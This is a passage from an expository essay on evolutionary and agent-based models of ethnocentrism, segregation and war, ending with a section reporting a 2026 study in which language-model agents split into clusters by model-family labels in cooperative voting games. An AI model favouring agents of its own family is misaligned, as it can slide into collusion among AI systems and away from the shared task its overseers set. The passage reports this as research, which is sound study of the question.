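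If observers apply the same norm in all three cases, cooperation is stable only when agents help both groups and the norm is simple standing or stern judging. Complete in-group favouritism requires a double standard, in which an agent that refuses to help an outsider in good standing keeps its good reputation within its own group. Refusing to help anyone is stable under every norm, so a consistent norm does not guarantee cooperation.

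Even full cooperation requires enough meetings inside the group. Let q be the share of meetings that are between members of the same group. An agent that helps everyone earns b − c per round. If it starts refusing everyone, its own group stops helping it, but outsiders see only its group's good name and continue to help. It then earns (1 − q)b, so refusing does not pay as long as

qb > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, a cooperator earns 2 and a defector earns 1.5. At q = 0.25, the defector earns 2.25 and cooperation breaks down. Group reputations conceal individual defectors, so too much contact between groups can destroy cooperation between them.

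Masuda's analysis is static, so it shows which norms could last but not whether a population would adopt them. It also assumes that everyone shares the same norms, but people may well use double standards. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea that Masuda discusses, people punished members of their own group more when the victim was also a member than when the victim was an outsider. It is also unclear how far people use the information these norms require. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, say the evidence is mixed on whether people consider the recipient's reputation.

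Favouritism can also arise without a double standard. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012) finds favouritism when members of a group share opinions only with each other, especially under stern judging. If the red group thinks well of an agent and the blue group thinks badly of it, a red agent who helps that agent gains a good reputation among reds and a bad one among blues, so the disagreement spreads to the helper.

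Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, found that cooperation depends less on whether agents judge individuals or whole groups than on how widely they share their judgements. Favouritism appeared when groups kept separate opinions, but not when everyone shared one opinion or each agent had its own. Stereotypes increased cooperation when they were shared more widely than individual reputations. But agents did not reliably adopt whatever was best for the population, and stereotyping could spread even when it reduced cooperation.

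### Prejudice as a trait that evolves

*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) models agents that can discount the reputations of outsiders. Each of the 100 agents has a prejudice level between 0 and 1, and those with the same fixed trait and the same prejudice level form a group. Agents usually evolve to help anyone whose reputation is at least as good as their own. Without prejudice, an agent with a reputation of 3 would help an outsider with a reputation of 4, but at a prejudice level of 0.5 it counts the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses. Its own group treats the refusal as justified, but its reputation in the wider population can suffer.

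Whether that wider reputation matters depends on how often agents deal with outsiders. Whitaker and colleagues varied this separately from how often agents copied strategies from their own group. Three combinations of the two each produced roughly 70% cooperation, but very different levels of prejudice.

| Meetings within the group (%) | Copying within the group (%) | Average prejudice level |
|---|---|---|
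| 0–10 | 50 | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70 | 30 | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90 | 90 | 0.6–0.7 |

This is good evidence that cooperation does not require prejudice. But the researchers imposed these conditions. When agents could evolve their own habits of meeting and copying, they came to deal mainly with their own group, and prejudice emerged within 10,000 generations. Prejudice was also hard to reverse. In a population that started fully prejudiced, it fell only when about 90% of meetings were with outsiders, and it fell further when there were more fixed traits.

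Prejudice increased when the groups were unequal in size. When one of two groups contained 90% of the agents, prejudice spread first in the minority, where agents were more likely to copy a successful prejudiced member, and then in the majority. In all these runs, helpers gave up 70% as much as recipients gained, and Whitaker and colleagues say that there would be less prejudice if helpers gave up less.

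### Goods that both groups share

In *The evolution of universal cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) model two groups of four agents who can cooperate in two ways. An agent can pay 1 to produce either 2 units shared by its own group or 3 units shared by all eight agents. Its own share is only 0.5 or 0.375, so it always earns more in this stage by keeping its money. Agents then meet in pairs, and each can pay 1 to give its partner a larger benefit. Universal cooperators reward other universal cooperators, parochial cooperators reward parochial cooperators in their own group, and free-riders reward nobody.

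If agents meet only their own group in the second stage, parochial cooperators win. When one group contributes to the common good and the other contributes only to its own group's good, members of the first group earn 1.5 each and members of the second earn 3.5, because the second group benefits from both goods. Agents copy whoever earns more, so members of the first group also start contributing only to their own group's good.

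When agents are equally likely to meet members of either group, universal cooperators can reward one another across groups, while parochial cooperators get help only from their own group. Universal cooperation then wins if help in the second stage is valuable enough. It won at a benefit of 7, but at 2.5 free-riders took over, even though parochial cooperation survived at that level when the groups stayed apart. Mixing the groups can therefore destroy existing cooperation. In further simulations, larger groups made universal cooperation easier, and dividing the population into more groups made it harder.

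Gross and colleagues tested the prediction on 336 people, who played for 20 rounds. The estimated probability of contributing to the common good was 52% when participants met only their own group in the second stage and 73% when they met both groups. Contributions to the group's own good fell from 37% to 20%. Participants rewarded universal cooperators more than parochial ones only when they met both groups. Because the researchers decided who met whom, this is much better evidence of a causal effect than the correlations across US states.

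The 52% doesn't fit the theory well, though, since the simulations predict mostly parochial cooperation in that condition. More prosocial participants contributed more to the common good in both conditions, so some people apparently didn't need the incentive.

A sceptic could also object that universal cooperation is more efficient from the start, because the common good produces 3 units and the group's good only 2. Wider cooperation also requires agents to see what their partners contributed and whether they had rewarded others. When agents could not detect cooperators who skipped the rewarding stage, those cooperators spread, and then free-riders did too.

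### Conditions for wider cooperation

For wider cooperation to win, an agent that refuses to cooperate with outsiders has to lose something later. It may lose a neighbour's help, a chance to reproduce, its standing in its own group or a reward from the other group. This loss offsets the advantage that ethnocentric agents have on the lattice. The exception is Hales and Edmonds's model, where agents redraw the group boundary.

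Contact between groups helps wider cooperation only if agents can learn how outsiders behave. In the model by Gross and colleagues, agents can see what an outsider contributed, and more contact favours universal cooperation. In Masuda's model, they can see only which group the outsider belongs to, and too much contact lets individuals cheat. Movement on the lattice also helps up to a point, but with too much of it, neighbours meet too rarely to hold each other to account.

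The benefit of help must also be large relative to what the helper loses, usually larger than in-group cooperation requires. The agents that win are mostly conditional cooperators, which refuse to help neighbours that refused them or agents with bad reputations. Agents that help everyone unconditionally take over the population only in the mating model.

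## What sorting by tag adds

On the lattice, agents of one colour live side by side because offspring settle next to their parents, and no agent chooses its neighbours. People often choose theirs, so groups could also cluster because their members move towards one another. If this sorting sustained cooperation as effectively as local birth does, the lattice result would depend much less on kinship.

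### Schelling's checkerboard

The standard model of such sorting contains no cooperation. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) asked how far two groups would separate without planning if individuals moved only to avoid being outnumbered. James Sakoda had published a related checkerboard model one issue earlier in the same journal. Sakoda's model attracted little notice, but Edmonds, Hales and Lessard-Phillips (2020) credit both men in *Simulation Models of Ethnocentrism and Diversity*.

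Schelling's procedure is simple enough to carry out by hand with two kinds of coin.

1. Scatter agents of two colours at random over a board, leaving 25% to 30% of the squares empty.
2. Pick an agent and look at its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares. The agent is satisfied if at least a set share of them, such as half, have its own colour.
3. If the agent is dissatisfied, move it to the nearest empty square where it would be satisfied.
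4. Continue until no agent wants to move.

A shorter version shows why sorting goes further than any agent requires. Four blue and four red agents occupy a row of ten sites, and each agent's neighbours are those within two sites on either side. Every agent wants at least half its neighbours to share its colour.

| Step | Sites 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Start | B B R B R B R R · · |
| The red agent at site 3 moves to site 9 | B B · B R B R R R · |
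| The blue agent at site 6 moves to site 3 | B B B B R · R R R · |
| The red agent at site 5 moves to site 6 | B B B B · R R R R · |

At the start, only the agents at sites 3 and 6 are dissatisfied. The red agent at site 5 has two red neighbours out of four, which is just enough to satisfy it. When the red agent at site 3 leaves, the agent at site 5 has only one red neighbour out of three, so it becomes dissatisfied too. After three moves the colours have separated completely, and the average share of neighbours of the same colour has risen from 48% to 92%.

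Schelling's main example had 138 agents on a board of 13 by 16 squares. At the start, about half of the agents' neighbours were of their own colour, and 43 agents were dissatisfied. By the time everyone was satisfied, about four-fifths of neighbours were of the same colour, and the share of agents with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 10% to 40%. When Schelling moved the agents in a different order, the average agent's neighbourhood, counting the agent itself, was 90% its own colour.

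Agents separated much less when they wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves. Like neighbours then outnumbered others by less than 1.5 to 1. Separation rose steeply as the demand went from 35% to 50%. Larger populations may separate more than Schelling's small boards did, because *Schelling Games on Graphs* (2019) cites later proofs that dissatisfied agents are likely to create very large regions of one colour even when the demand is low.

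### Separation without dislike

In one variant of this model, agents wanted three neighbours of their own colour and did not care who occupied the other five squares. Just over 75% of their neighbours still ended up sharing their colour. Allport's distinction applies here too, since attachment to one's own group can separate people who feel nothing about outsiders.

Agents that prefer mixed neighbourhoods may still separate if they also refuse to be in the minority. Schelling ran a version with 70 agents in a line, which settled into six single-colour blocks. Thirty of the agents had no neighbour of the other colour. An agent that wanted some could move towards the edge of its block, but it would not move into the next block, where it would be outnumbered, so the blocks remained.

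The outcome changed when Schelling's agents also set an upper limit on like neighbours, for example at least three and at most six out of eight. The minority then often spread out in lines through the majority, though this took many more moves. Berg, Hoffrage and Abramczuk (2010), in *Fast Acceptance by Common Experience*, propose that if people accept neighbours partly because they recognise them, occasional face-to-face meetings between groups could also keep neighbourhoods mixed.

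### Does the model explain real segregation?

The main empirical criticism is that real segregation has other causes. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. Schelling had conceded part of this. He left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and accepted that both might matter more than the process he studied. He also warned that you usually can't infer people's motives from the overall pattern, so a segregated city is not evidence for his mechanism.

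Swedish data illustrate the difficulty. Andersson, Berg and Dahlberg (2020) found that native residents moved away after refugees arrived, which looks like Schelling's process. But residents with foreign-born parents left at the same rate as others, so ethnic distance was probably not the main reason. Neighbourhoods also became more divided by social and economic position. Research at Linköping University found that a new job, a course of study or a change in the family affects moving far more than the make-up of the neighbourhood does. It also found that people become more likely to move when someone they know from the majority population moves, which resembles the chain of moves in the example above.

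Local birth also has a human counterpart in grown children who stay close to their ageing parents. To reduce segregation, Linköping University (2026) suggests good services for older adults in the areas where the most segregated groups live, so that their grown children need not stay nearby.

Some newer models add factors that Schelling left out. *Exploring the dynamics of neighbourhood ethnic segregation with agent-based modelling* (Zuccotti, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of Schelling's model to Bradford in which people weigh ethnic similarity against social and economic similarity and can only live where they can afford to. In *How different homophily preferences mitigate and spur ethnic and value segregation* (Paolillo and Lorenz, 2018), agents may look for neighbours who share their values instead of their ethnicity, which is an important difference for cooperation.

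### Meeting one's own colour more often

Jansson tested whether a tendency to meet one's own colour could replace the lattice. The agents had no location. When the program drew a partner for an agent, it gave each agent of the same colour a weight of w and each agent of another colour a weight of 1. The third column below shows the effect of this weighting if all colours are equally common.

| Colours | Weight w | Meetings within a colour (%) | Egoists (%) | Traitors (%) | Ethnocentric agents (%) | Universal cooperators (%) |
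|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 50 | 62.8 | 15.1 | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 77 | 58.5 | 24.5 | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 53.9 | 17.7 | 21.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 26.7 | 15.9 | 37.1 | 20.3 |

With four colours, stronger sorting reduced the share of ethnocentric agents from 16% to 11% and raised the share of traitors from 15% to 25%. Egoists remained the majority.

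To see why, suppose that every colour contains the same mix of strategies. All agents of one colour then receive the same amount of help on average, because their partners can see their colour but not their strategy. They differ only in what they give away. If a share q of meetings takes place within a colour, the average loss per meeting is

- egoist: 0
- traitor: (1 − q)c
- ethnocentric agent: qc
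- universal cooperator: c

At q = 0.5, ethnocentric agents and traitors lose the same amount, and in Jansson's runs with four colours the two strategies were about equally common. At q = 0.77, an ethnocentric agent loses more than three times as much as a traitor. Refusing to help outsiders reduces its loss only slightly, because it meets few of them.

Sorting by colour brings an agent more partners of its own colour, including the egoists among them. Cooperation needs sorting by strategy instead, which the models by Iyer and Killingback and by Bilancini and colleagues assume. The two kinds of sorting are easy to confuse, as in Bilancini and colleagues' example of churchgoers. A church full of Christians is sorted by tag, and this sorting favours cooperation only if those who attend are also more willing to help than other Christians are.

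*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) makes the same point in game-theoretic terms. A tag that is not tied to its carrier's behaviour is cheap talk, so it cannot change the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Evolving populations can still cooperate for a time, as in Traulsen and Nowak's cycles, until egoists with the same tag displace the cooperators.

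Only a very large number of colours reversed Jansson's result. In the three rows where half of all meetings are within a colour, the ethnocentric share rises from 16% with four colours to 21% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The amount of sorting is the same in all three, so the gain must come from what a shared colour indicates about the agents. A thousand agents spread evenly over a hundred colours would give each colour ten members. Jansson suggests that agents of one colour are then either few or a cluster of relatives that help one another, so sorting by tag works because it sorts by family.

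Other models without a lattice fit this pattern. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes an earlier model by Hales in which agents play only with partners that have exactly the same tag. Cooperation flourishes if there are enough tags, although the tags of the cooperative groups keep changing. In *Phenotype affinity mediated interactions can facilitate the evolution of cooperation* (2018), agents are more likely to play with each other the more traits they share. This model need not contradict Jansson, because a combination of several traits can identify a much smaller group than one of four colours can.

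### Moving towards one's own colour

Jansson's agents met their own colour more often but had no location. Ichinose, Saito and colleagues (2015), in *Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation*, combined Schelling's movement with a cooperation game on a lattice of 50 by 50 sites, 90% of them occupied. Agents are red or green and never die or reproduce. Each has one probability of cooperating with its own colour, another for the other colour, and a preference about its neighbours' colours. An agent plays with up to eight neighbours, then copies all three traits from the neighbour that earned most, unless it earned more itself. It moves to a random empty site if too many neighbours have the wrong colour. Agents keep their own colour when they copy, so colour does not indicate descent.

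An agent earns 1 for cooperating with a cooperator, 1 + b for defecting against one, and nothing against a defector, whichever move it makes. As the temptation b increased, the level of cooperation changed direction twice.

- With no temptation, agents cooperated with their own colour and the colours separated.
- As b rose to 0.26, cooperation shifted towards the other colour, until red and green formed a mixed, maze-like pattern.
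- Between 0.26 and 0.42, agents went back to cooperating with their own colour, and the colours separated again.
- Above 0.42, cooperators no longer gained by clustering, and the colours were scattered at random.

These are averages over runs that could end differently. At b = 0.1, 91 runs out of 100 ended in separation.

Ichinose and colleagues also let agents move at random. At b = 0.1, a little random movement raised cooperation slightly, but cooperation stayed well below the level with colour-guided movement. The separated populations evolved a preference much like the one Schelling had assumed, with agents typically moving when more than about 60% of their neighbours had the other colour. Schelling never explained why fairly tolerant people should care about their neighbours' colour, but in this model they come to care because living among their own colour brings more cooperation.

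Sorting by colour helps here but failed in Jansson's runs, probably because agents here settle next to one another and then copy their neighbours. Agents that gathered by colour therefore come to share a strategy too, and the strategy is what matters. Jansson's agents drew partners from the whole population, so a helpful group of one colour had no separate area in which to interact.

The test was also easier. An agent facing a defector earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, whereas in the donation game it earns c less by cooperating. Every agent began as either ethnocentric or a traitor, and strategies mutated in very small steps, so cooperation never had to establish itself among egoists, unlike in Hammond and Axelrod's hardest test.

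The separated outcome also became less common when agents had more neighbours, and it required a crowded lattice. With three or four colours and little temptation to defect, agents cooperated with agents of other colours instead, because they met those agents more often.

Agents might also choose partners by behaviour. In *A network agent-based model of ethnocentrism and intergroup cooperation*, members of a majority and a minority change their social ties based on how alike they are and whether their partners refuse to cooperate. Depending on the conditions, the result is ethnocentrism or cooperation between the groups. Dropping partners that refuse to help sorts agents directly by strategy, while choosing partners by colour does so only if colour predicts behaviour.

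How agents move may matter less than how many arrive from outside. Jeong and colleagues cite an earlier tag model in which the immigration rate alone predicted the share of ethnocentric agents, even though the agents moved in different ways.

### Separation and conflict

None of these agents can attack. Bravo (2014), in *The Dangers Of Ethnocentrism*, replicated Hammond and Axelrod's model and then let agents harm others, to find out when xenophobia would evolve alongside ethnocentric cooperation or in place of it. Bravo and Yantseva later extended this work in *Cooperation and Conflict in Segregated Populations*, and compared their model with data on social unrest and cooperative behaviour in Swedish municipalities. According to Edmonds and colleagues, the data supported the model's predictions about conflict but not about cooperation, which they think casts doubt on Hammond and Axelrod's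 argument. The doubt is reasonable, but the measures of cooperation were indirect, so the mismatch could be partly due to the data.

There is better evidence that separation itself can produce bias. In *The Effect of Segregation on Intergroup Relations*, Enos and Celaya randomly assigned people to segregated or mixed arrangements in a laboratory. Segregation made them favour their own group in decisions that cost them something. If that holds outside the laboratory, a mild preference like the one in Schelling's model could separate people, and the separation could then strengthen the preference.

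Separation can also help a group act together. Takács (2007), in *Effects of Network Segregation in Intergroup Conflict*, describes how dense ties within a group let members pressure one another to contribute. When the group's common project is a fight with another group, this pressure makes harmful conflict more likely. But separation also gives groups fewer occasions for violence. In simulations of possible futures for Jerusalem, Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues (2014), in *Group Segregation and Urban Violence*, found that arrangements that reduced contact between groups tended to reduce violence, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the social distance between the groups.

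## What the models can and cannot explain about human groups

A simulation in which favouritism evolves can support three different claims: that its mechanism could have produced favouritism in people, that it did, and that it explains how people treat outsiders now. More runs of the program can strengthen only the first. To show the second, researchers need evidence of how early humans lived and died. The third also has to allow for what people learn.

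The modellers' explicit claims are mostly about what is possible. Hammond and Axelrod say only that ethnocentrism need not depend on complex thinking, and Choi and Bowles write that they "have not shown that a warlike genetic predisposition exists".

In the Papua New Guinea experiment, when someone treated a member of their group ungenerously, people punished the offender more if the offender was an outsider. Punishment cost the target three times what it cost the punisher, so it improved the relative position of the punisher's group. Choi and Bowles offer their model as a plausible explanation. This is a claim about present behaviour, but the model leaves out learning. In an interview with Conner (2008), in *With Love Comes War*, Bowles also drew policy advice from the findings, saying that governments should appeal to altruism as well as self-interest. The simulation doesn't test whether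 this advice is good.

### How many foragers died in war

*Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (Bowles, 2009) examines whether ancestral wars killed enough people to affect evolution. Bowles collected 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of the share of deaths due to war. They average 14% and range from zero at a site in Niger to 46% at a cemetery in Nubia. Bowles defines war as any event in which members of one group act together to hurt someone in another group, including the ambush of a single person.

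Bowles then calculated the largest fraction of its reproductive success that an altruist could give up while altruism still spread through success in war. If δ is the share of deaths due to war, the limit is

c* = 4δλ × [F/(1 − F) + 1/n].

F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the number of group members in one generation. λ measures how much additional altruists raise a group's chance of winning. At λ = 2, a group with 5 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60% of its wars instead of 50%.

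Bowles could combine death rates from three forager groups in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, with genetic data from the same region, where F is 0.04. The table uses groups of 26. Bowles calculated the limits for λ = 2, and the last column uses the same formula with a smaller λ.

| Group | Deaths due to war (%) | Limit at λ = 2 | Limit at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
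| Tiwi | 10.0 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Anbara | 4.5 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

A cost of 0.03 is substantial, because without war a trait that costly would fall from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations. But the limit depends heavily on λ, and Bowles acknowledges that there is no way to estimate λ for hunter-gatherers.

The genetic figures are firmer. Across 18 estimates from hunter-gatherer populations, the median F is 0.075, almost twice the Arnhem Land value. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, a report on Bowles's 2006 paper, describes members of many such groups as slightly less closely related than cousins. But these figures come from recent populations, so they apply to the distant past only if groups then were about as genetically distinct from one another.

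For some kinds of altruism, the death rate does not matter. In one of Bowles's examples, everyone on the losing side dies, and altruists on the winning side face an additional 20% risk of death. Their average loss is then 0.2δ. The limit is also proportional to δ, so δ cancels. With the Arnhem Land figures, this kind of bravery spreads whenever λ is above about 0.62, however rare war is. The death rate does matter for traits that also reduce fitness in peacetime, as both traits do in Choi and Bowles's model.

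Bowles also converts a death rate of 14% into a 28% chance per generation of a war in which one group disappears and the other takes its land. This is probably the weakest step, because Bowles expects that most hostile contact was intermittent, with occasional casualties. If the same number of people died in scattered ambushes that left both groups in place, a group would gain much less from having more altruists.

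### Murders, feuds and raids

The anthropologists Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, dispute that mobile foragers often went to war. They classified all 148 killings described in the main early ethnographies of 21 such societies, which they took from a standard cross-cultural sample. Half arose from personal disputes, such as two men competing for a woman, and a third were between groups. The Tiwi accounted for 38 of the 50 killings between groups. In the other 20 societies, only 15% of killings were between groups. Ten of the 21 societies had no killing by more than one person.

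Fry and Söderberg also objected that Bowles's data included massacres of indigenous people by ranchers and settlers. Bowles (2013) replied in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* that only two of the 23 estimates included deaths in conflicts with people who were not hunter-gatherers, and that removing both lowers the average from 14% to 13%.

More importantly, according to the reply, Fry and Söderberg measured the share of killings that were acts of war, whereas the formula needs the share of all deaths caused by war. The Tiwi are the most violent society in Fry and Söderberg's sample, but their share of deaths from war, 10%, is below the average in Bowles's sample.

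Bowles adds that motives are irrelevant to selection because, if several members of a group kill an outsider, the effect on the population is the same whether they wanted land or revenge. This is only partly right, since a revenge killing wins no territory if both groups then go home. The distinction between feud and war therefore still matters in the war model.

Each side also has a sampling problem. Bowles points out that Fry and Söderberg left out settled foragers, who may have been common before farming, and studied only societies under government authority, which probably suppressed some of the fighting. But some of Bowles's ethnographic estimates are just as recent, including one from the Philippines for 1936 to 1950.

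*The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024), a later review, identifies a more serious flaw in Fry and Söderberg's count. The count omits raids for which the ethnographer didn't say how many people died. For the Yukaghir of Siberia, the data list one lethal event, a case of cannibalism during starvation. But the same ethnography describes villages keeping watch against raids, and attackers who killed a watchman and sleeping warriors before seizing a camp. Glowacki found similar passages about the Kaska, the Micmac, the Andaman Islanders and others.

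Glowacki concludes that most recorded foragers fought wars at least occasionally, which seems the best reading of the evidence. This is a weaker claim than that war caused an average of 14% of deaths. Glowacki also argues that even rare wars can exert strong selection. Bowles's formula supports this for bravery that does not reduce fitness in peacetime, but not for altruism that reduces fitness by a fixed amount. The largest reduction at which such altruism could evolve would be fourteen times smaller if war caused 1% of deaths instead of 14%.

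### What skeletons can settle

Skeletons could in principle show how common violence was before farming, but few survive from the relevant period. Glowacki lists the human remains from African sites between about 200,000 and 10,000 years ago, and most of the older ones are teeth or fragments of bone. Violent injuries also don't always mark the skeleton. Bowles cites studies of arrow wounds treated by US Army surgeons, in which fewer than a third of the arrows struck bone. On the other hand, archaeologists may be more likely to publish violent deaths than peaceful ones.

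The strongest early evidence comes from Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, the cemetery behind Bowles's figure of 46%. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues (2021), in *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, re-examined the remains of 61 people who lived more than 13,000 years ago and found over 100 previously unrecorded injuries. Of the 61 people, 41 had injuries, and some of the injuries had healed, which suggests repeated attacks rather than one battle. However, all 41 may not have died from their injuries.

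Ten of twelve articulated skeletons from Nataruk in Kenya, dating to about 10,000 years ago, show apparently lethal injuries. The injuries suggest a massacre, but *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence* reports that Stojanowski and colleagues attribute some of them to damage after death.

Recent finds add more possible cases of violence. Sparacello, Thun Hohenstein and colleagues, in *Projectile weapon injuries in the Riparo Tagliente burial*, interpret marks on bones from northern Italy as evidence of conflict between groups. Stimpson, Wilshaw and colleagues (2025), in *TBH1*, describe a 12,000-year-old skeleton and a projectile point from Southeast Asia. Archaeology's *Jaw Wound in 90,000-Year-Old Fossil Points to Violence Among Modern Humans* (2026) describes a much older injury, in a person from Qafzeh Cave in Israel who lived between 92,000 and 145,000 years ago. The person survived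 long enough for the bone to start healing, and the researchers think violence is a more likely cause than an accident.

A wound in one person can't show whether the attacker belonged to another group. Larger samples can be ambiguous too. *Aboriginal Australian weapons and human efficiency* cites a survey of more than 1,400 Australian skeletons in which 3.9% of men and 5.0% of women had forearm fractures typical of warding off a blow. The fractures could have come from domestic violence, fights between camps or formal combat. Injuries also can't show whether the winners' children took over the losers' land, which the war model requires.

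### Do people who help their group also harm outsiders?

Ordinary conflict games can't separate loyalty from hostility, because helping one's own side also hurts the other. *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) solved this with the kind of game Weisel used, in which players can pay to help their own group with or without harming the other.

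Experiments with this game suggest that players are motivated mainly by the wish to help their own group. When groups of three played each other repeatedly, conflict also fell significantly if players could help their own group without harming the other.

Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied football fans and supporters of political parties because strangers in a laboratory may have no reason to hate each other. Hostility still played a lesser role when players could express it only by harming the other group, but it became important when they could express it by withholding a benefit, especially between groups with strong enmity.

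These results are evidence against a general desire to hurt outsiders, but they test the war model less directly. The harmful option helps a player's own group no more than the harmless one does, whereas fighting in the model can win territory. People who choose not to harm outsiders when it brings their group no extra benefit might still fight for land.

In *Parochial altruism: does it explain modern human group psychology?*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2016) reason that if selection between groups shaped human psychology, people should help their own group unconditionally and attack outsiders at a cost to themselves, even without provocation or anything to gain. Cooperation within groups should also accompany aggression between them. Their review of laboratory experiments found no support for unconditional help, which suggests that people may favour their own group because they expect its members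 to help them in return.

*An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* (Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, 2015) also found no link between how generous participants were to their own group and how strongly they favoured it over another. Participants played public goods and trust games with members of both groups.

This counts against the popular idea of a parochial altruist personality, but probably not against Choi and Bowles's simulation. In the simulation, inheritance does not link the two traits, and even in the warlike state, parochial altruists are no more common than the 72% that chance alone would produce. The model therefore predicts that both traits will be common in the same populations, but not that the more altruistic members will be more hostile.

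Comparisons between people with more and less exposure to conflict come closer to that prediction. Among the Nyangatom, only the part about altruism held. The war model is not needed to explain that part, since people near an enemy may help one another because they need each other more.

Field evidence also shows enemies cooperating after war. Glowacki describes a peacemaking ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which two hostile groups expressed their anger, wept together, exchanged weapons and then camped together for a few days. The Ona of Tierra del Fuego let former enemies shoot blunted arrows at them before resuming friendly relations. In Choi and Bowles's model, an agent that inherits hostility keeps it for life, so it cannot reconcile with enemies as these people did.

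### What the models leave out

Most of the models share the simplification that causes this problem. They use a single inherited rule to represent an attitude that people can change within days, and that may differ from one neighbouring group to the next. Tags are usually just as rigid. Human groups also deal with each other in more ways than helping, refusing to help and fighting. According to Glowacki, for example, people in southern Africa exchanged eggshell beads over more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning 50,000 years ago.

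Edmonds and colleagues are more concerned that models of racism leave out power and history. The agents usually have no leaders or institutions, and none has power over another. Runs start from random conditions, as if groups had no history. A model like this can show how an arbitrary marker comes to matter, but it can't show why one particular group became a target or how another gained the power to exclude it. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that leaving power out could even be seen as complicity with it, because the omission hides its role.

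They also consider it dangerous to present most of these models as predictive, and they warn that policymakers may look for models that fit their existing beliefs. Much of their criticism is about how people use the models. They argue that social scientists may understand that a simple simulation only illustrates an idea, while researchers from technical fields tend to apply it to the world without clearly connecting it to data.

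Even if a model matched the data, other explanations would match them equally well. Kinship, reciprocity within groups and cultural learning can each lead people to favour their own group. Evidence of frequent war would also not show whether this behaviour evolved genetically or culturally. Bowles notes that his calculation applies even more strongly to culturally transmitted behaviour, because groups differ more in culture than in genes. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues argue for the cultural explanation in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*.

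Skeletons from the Nile Valley give some reason to take cultural explanations seriously. In a sample of 382 that Glowacki discusses, injuries from violence became less common as populations grew denser. New alliances and ways of settling disputes may explain the decline, although nobody can observe them directly.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The modellers' best reply is that a simple model is meant to show what is possible, which it can do even if its agents are unrealistic. Bowles adds that researchers need a formal model to know which quantities to measure. Without one, they argue about whether war was "pervasive", a word with no definite meaning for selection. His exchange with Fry and Söderberg supports him on this point. But knowing which quantities matter helps only partly, because nobody can measure one of them, λ.

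The rival explanations do make some different predictions.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Kin selection | Favouritism tracks actual relatedness and weakens towards unrelated people with the same marker |
| Reciprocity within groups | People stop favouring their own group when recipients can't find out which group the giver belongs to |
| Cultural learning | Children raised in another group acquire its attitudes, and attitudes change soon after institutions do |
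| Genetic evolution through war | Victors' descendants repeatedly replaced defeated groups, and inherited differences affect both altruism and hostility |

Experimenters can test the prediction about reciprocity directly by hiding which group the giver belongs to. The predictions about war are much harder to test. Ancient DNA from people buried before and after a violent episode could show whether one population replaced another, but the newcomers might have moved in after a drought or an epidemic emptied the land. Convincing evidence would have to show injuries and replacement together at many sites, and show separately that the winners were more altruistic than the losers.

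## Whether language-model agents favour their own model family

Language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are programs trained on large amounts of text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which work through tasks and exchange messages with other agents. An agent may learn which model family its partners belong to from their names or from its prompt, the text containing its instructions. The family name then works like a tag. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether this tag changes how agents treat one another.

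The agents in these experiments have no parents or offspring, so any favouritism has to come from their training or from what they read during the test. On the lattice, colour and descent nearly always went together, but here researchers can give a Gemma agent a Qwen label to separate the effect of the label from the effect of real resemblance.

### Groups that split along family labels

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). In the game Leader Election, every agent votes for a group member each round and sends its vote and a short message to two others. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In a second game, Exclusion, agents vote to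 remove members until only a few remain. The group wins or loses together in both games, so no agent gains by supporting its own family.

Each version ran 50 times. Agents saw no family labels, true labels, or shuffled labels that gave every agent a false family. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes and scored how well the clusters matched the families. A score near 0 means the match was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

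| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True labels | True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False labels | Labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| False labels | True families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

All 24 experiments with true or false labels met the researchers' criterion for a split along the labels, and none of the 12 without labels did. In two experiments with nine agents and false labels, the clusters also matched the true families. But in those groups, any shuffle of the labels had to give all members of one family the same false label.

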